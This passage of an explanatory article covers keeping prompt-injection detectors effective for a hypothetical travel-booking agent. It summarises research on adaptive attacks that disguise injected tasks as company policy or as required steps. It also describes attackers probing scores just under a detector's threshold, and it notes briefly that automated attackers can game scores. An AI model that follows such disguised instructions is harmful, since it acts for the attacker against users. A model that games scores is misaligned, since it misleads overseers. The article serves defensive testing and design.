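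People were even more effective than the search. At least one participant succeeded in each of 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario, while the search ran only once. The best participant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

Many of the successful texts present the attacker's task as a company policy or as a step the agent has to complete before it can help the user, so they don't look like attacks. A detector can't flag all of them without also flagging many genuine policies.

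### What this means for ordinary attacks

These success rates don't measure how often attacks succeed in everyday use. The search could try hundreds of versions of an attack on the same user task and see how the agent responded to each. An attacker who posts a hotel review usually doesn't know what the next guest will ask the agent, and gets no feedback from that guest's conversation.

But if the travel assistant is open to the public, the reviewer can practise first by creating an account, asking about the hotel and seeing what the assistant does. On the table's two models, successful searches typically needed between 13 and 110 queries, which a determined person could send in a day or two. Other people can then copy any text that works.

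Average recall in production can also hide this risk. Suppose that 99 of every 100 attacks are copies of known ones, and the detector catches 95% of those but only 10% of adaptive attacks. Its overall recall is still 94%, although it misses nine out of ten adaptive attacks, which come from the people most likely to be after a valuable target.

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they're easy to deploy and can stop some unsophisticated attacks. Pattern lists have the same advantages and cost even less. If someone posts the same malicious review on 500 hotel pages and the company discovers one of them, a single new rule can block the other 499 within minutes. Retraining a classifier would take longer, and the new version might still miss this text. A developer can also tell a hotel owner who complains exactly which words triggered a rule.

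The company should therefore keep its list but not rely on it to stop someone who has read it.

### A maintenance routine

The company should start by recording when and where it found each attack, and which family it belongs to, such as forged turns or requests for the system prompt. For each rule, it should record who wrote it and which attack prompted it. It can then repeat the following checks every month or quarter:

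1. **Test on later attacks.** Choose a cut-off date, build or train the detector only with attacks from before it, and measure recall on those from after it. Put near-copies of the same attack on the same side, or the test will mostly measure memory.
2. **Leave out whole families.** Remove every forged turn from the training data and test only on forged turns, then do the same with each of the other families. Report each result separately, because good recall on one family can hide a total failure on another.
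3. **Collect new harmless texts.** Take them from recent traffic and include new languages, new tools and plenty of texts with attack-like words, such as security newsletters and booking instructions. People should check the sample for real attacks. Old harmless texts are less useful because developers have usually adjusted the rules to fit them.
4. **Let someone try to break it.** Give a colleague the rules, a test copy of the agent and a fixed budget, perhaps 200 queries. Nasr and colleagues' search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. A person should check the apparent successes, since automated attackers sometimes find ways to get a high score without achieving the real goal.

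Small tests won't detect a gradual decline in the detector's performance. If recall falls from 95% to 90%, the company needs about 220 attacks in each of the two tests for the difference to be twice its standard error. Measuring very low false positive rates takes even larger samples. A detector that raises no false alarms on 30,000 harmless texts could still have a true false positive rate of up to 0.01%, which would mean about 100 false alarms a day if it checks a million tool results daily.

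A new model, chat template, tokenizer or tool calls for an immediate review, as does a change in the format of a tool's output. After a model change, the company should rerun attacks that failed against the previous model as well as those that succeeded, because the new model may be able to interpret more of them.

**Expiry dates.** Each rule should have a date, perhaps six months away, by which someone has to renew it. To decide, the company can calculate what the rule adds to the rest of the detector:

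added recall = |Aᵣ \ B| / |A|,

where A is the set of test attacks, Aᵣ is the set that rule r flags, and B is the set that any other rule or classifier flags. A rule that adds nothing and causes false alarms can go. If it adds nothing but also does no harm, the company might keep it as a backup or use it only for logging. Rules shouldn't switch off automatically when they expire, since an attacker could then just wait and reuse an old attack.

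### Signs of decay in the logs

Between tests, the logs can show that something has changed. According to The Hacker News, the TokenBreak researchers recommend recording misclassifications and looking for patterns that suggest manipulation. The travel company could look for these signs:

| Sign | Possible causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A rule stops matching anything | Attackers have changed their wording, or the detector no longer receives a tool's text | Send a known attack through each tool |
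| Newly confirmed attacks score closer to the threshold | Attacks are becoming less like the training data | Repeat the test on later attacks and retrain if necessary |
| One account or website produces many scores just below the threshold | Someone may be trying out different versions | Compare the texts from that source |
| Familiar words split into unusual tokens more often | Deliberate misspellings, typing errors or a new language | Read a sample and correct the spelling before a second scan |
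| False alarms rise after a product launch | New customers or document types | Add these texts to the harmless set |
| The server refuses more unapproved actions that no alarm preceded | The detector is missing attacks, or a new model makes more mistakes | Read what the agent saw before each action |

The last sign is the most useful because it doesn't depend on the detector recognising the attack. For example, if the detector raised no alarm before 10 of 50 refused bookings in January and 30 of 60 in June, the unflagged share has risen from 20% to 50%. Some of these bookings will be the agent's own mistakes rather than attacks, so someone has to read them before concluding that recall has fallen.

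### What has to hold when detection fails

A company can estimate the daily damage from attacks as

damage = N × (1 − R) × s × h,

where N is the number of attacks, R is the detector's recall, s is the share of undetected attacks that the agent follows, and h is the average harm from each success. Suppose there are 100 attacks a day, the agent follows 20% of those the detector misses, and each success costs €500. With a recall of 95%, the damage is €500 a day. If attackers adapt and recall falls to 10%, it rises to €9,000.

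Suppose the agent can't spend money without approval, and the worst an attacker can do is add a hotel to a user's saved list, which costs €2 to fix. Even at a recall of 10%, the damage is only €36 a day. These numbers are invented, but they show why limiting what the agent can do protects the company better than a few more points of recall.

**Permissions.** The travel assistant should have only the access its current task requires. While it compares hotels, it needs to search and read but doesn't need the user's saved card or old invoices. When it makes a booking, the server can give it access to that one booking, with a maximum price and an expiry time. The company should also restrict where the agent can send data, because even a read-only agent can leak information through a web address it opens. As with the approval check, the server has to enforce these limits.

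The agent should ask the user to confirm any action that is expensive or hard to undo. The confirmation screen should take the hotel, dates and price from the actual tool call, because an attacker could control a summary written by the model. People will stop reading the screen if it appears too often, so it makes sense to let the agent do harmless things, like saving a hotel, without asking. Confirmation can't catch every manipulation, since a user may approve a bad hotel that the assistant recommended because of a malicious review.

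**Separating data from control.** A stricter design prevents outside text from deciding which steps the agent takes. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and other researchers presented in 2025, belongs to this group, and Nasr and colleagues describe such designs as "plan-then-execute". For the travel assistant, it could work roughly like this:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request for a quiet room in Lisbon under 150 euros. It writes a fixed plan to search for hotels, read their pages, compare prices and noise, and show the user the three best.
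2. Ordinary software carries out the plan step by step.
3. A second model reads the hotel pages. It has no tools and can only fill in fields such as the price and a noise rating.
4. The software sorts the results and shows them to the user.

A review containing an instruction to book a suite at another hotel cannot add that booking to this plan, even if the review uses reserved markers, imitates the user or contains wording that is new to every detector. The review can still influence the values in the fields, for example by describing a hotel next to a nightclub as silent, so the design protects the agent's actions better than its answers.

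Nasr and colleagues left these defences out of their search because the attack was bound to fail in most of the cases they had selected. They also point out that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce how much the agent can do. If a user asks the assistant to follow the check-in instructions in a hotel's email, for instance, the planner can't know the steps until something has read the email. Letting the email determine the plan would bring back the original problem.

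The travel company can use different designs for different tasks. It can use fixed plans for bookings, cancellations and payments, where the steps are predictable and mistakes are expensive. For open-ended research, it can use a flexible agent that can read any source but has no access to the user's money or private data. When a request needs both open-ended reading and that access, like the one about the hotel's email, the assistant should ask the user to approve each consequential step, which makes it slower and less convenient for those tasks.
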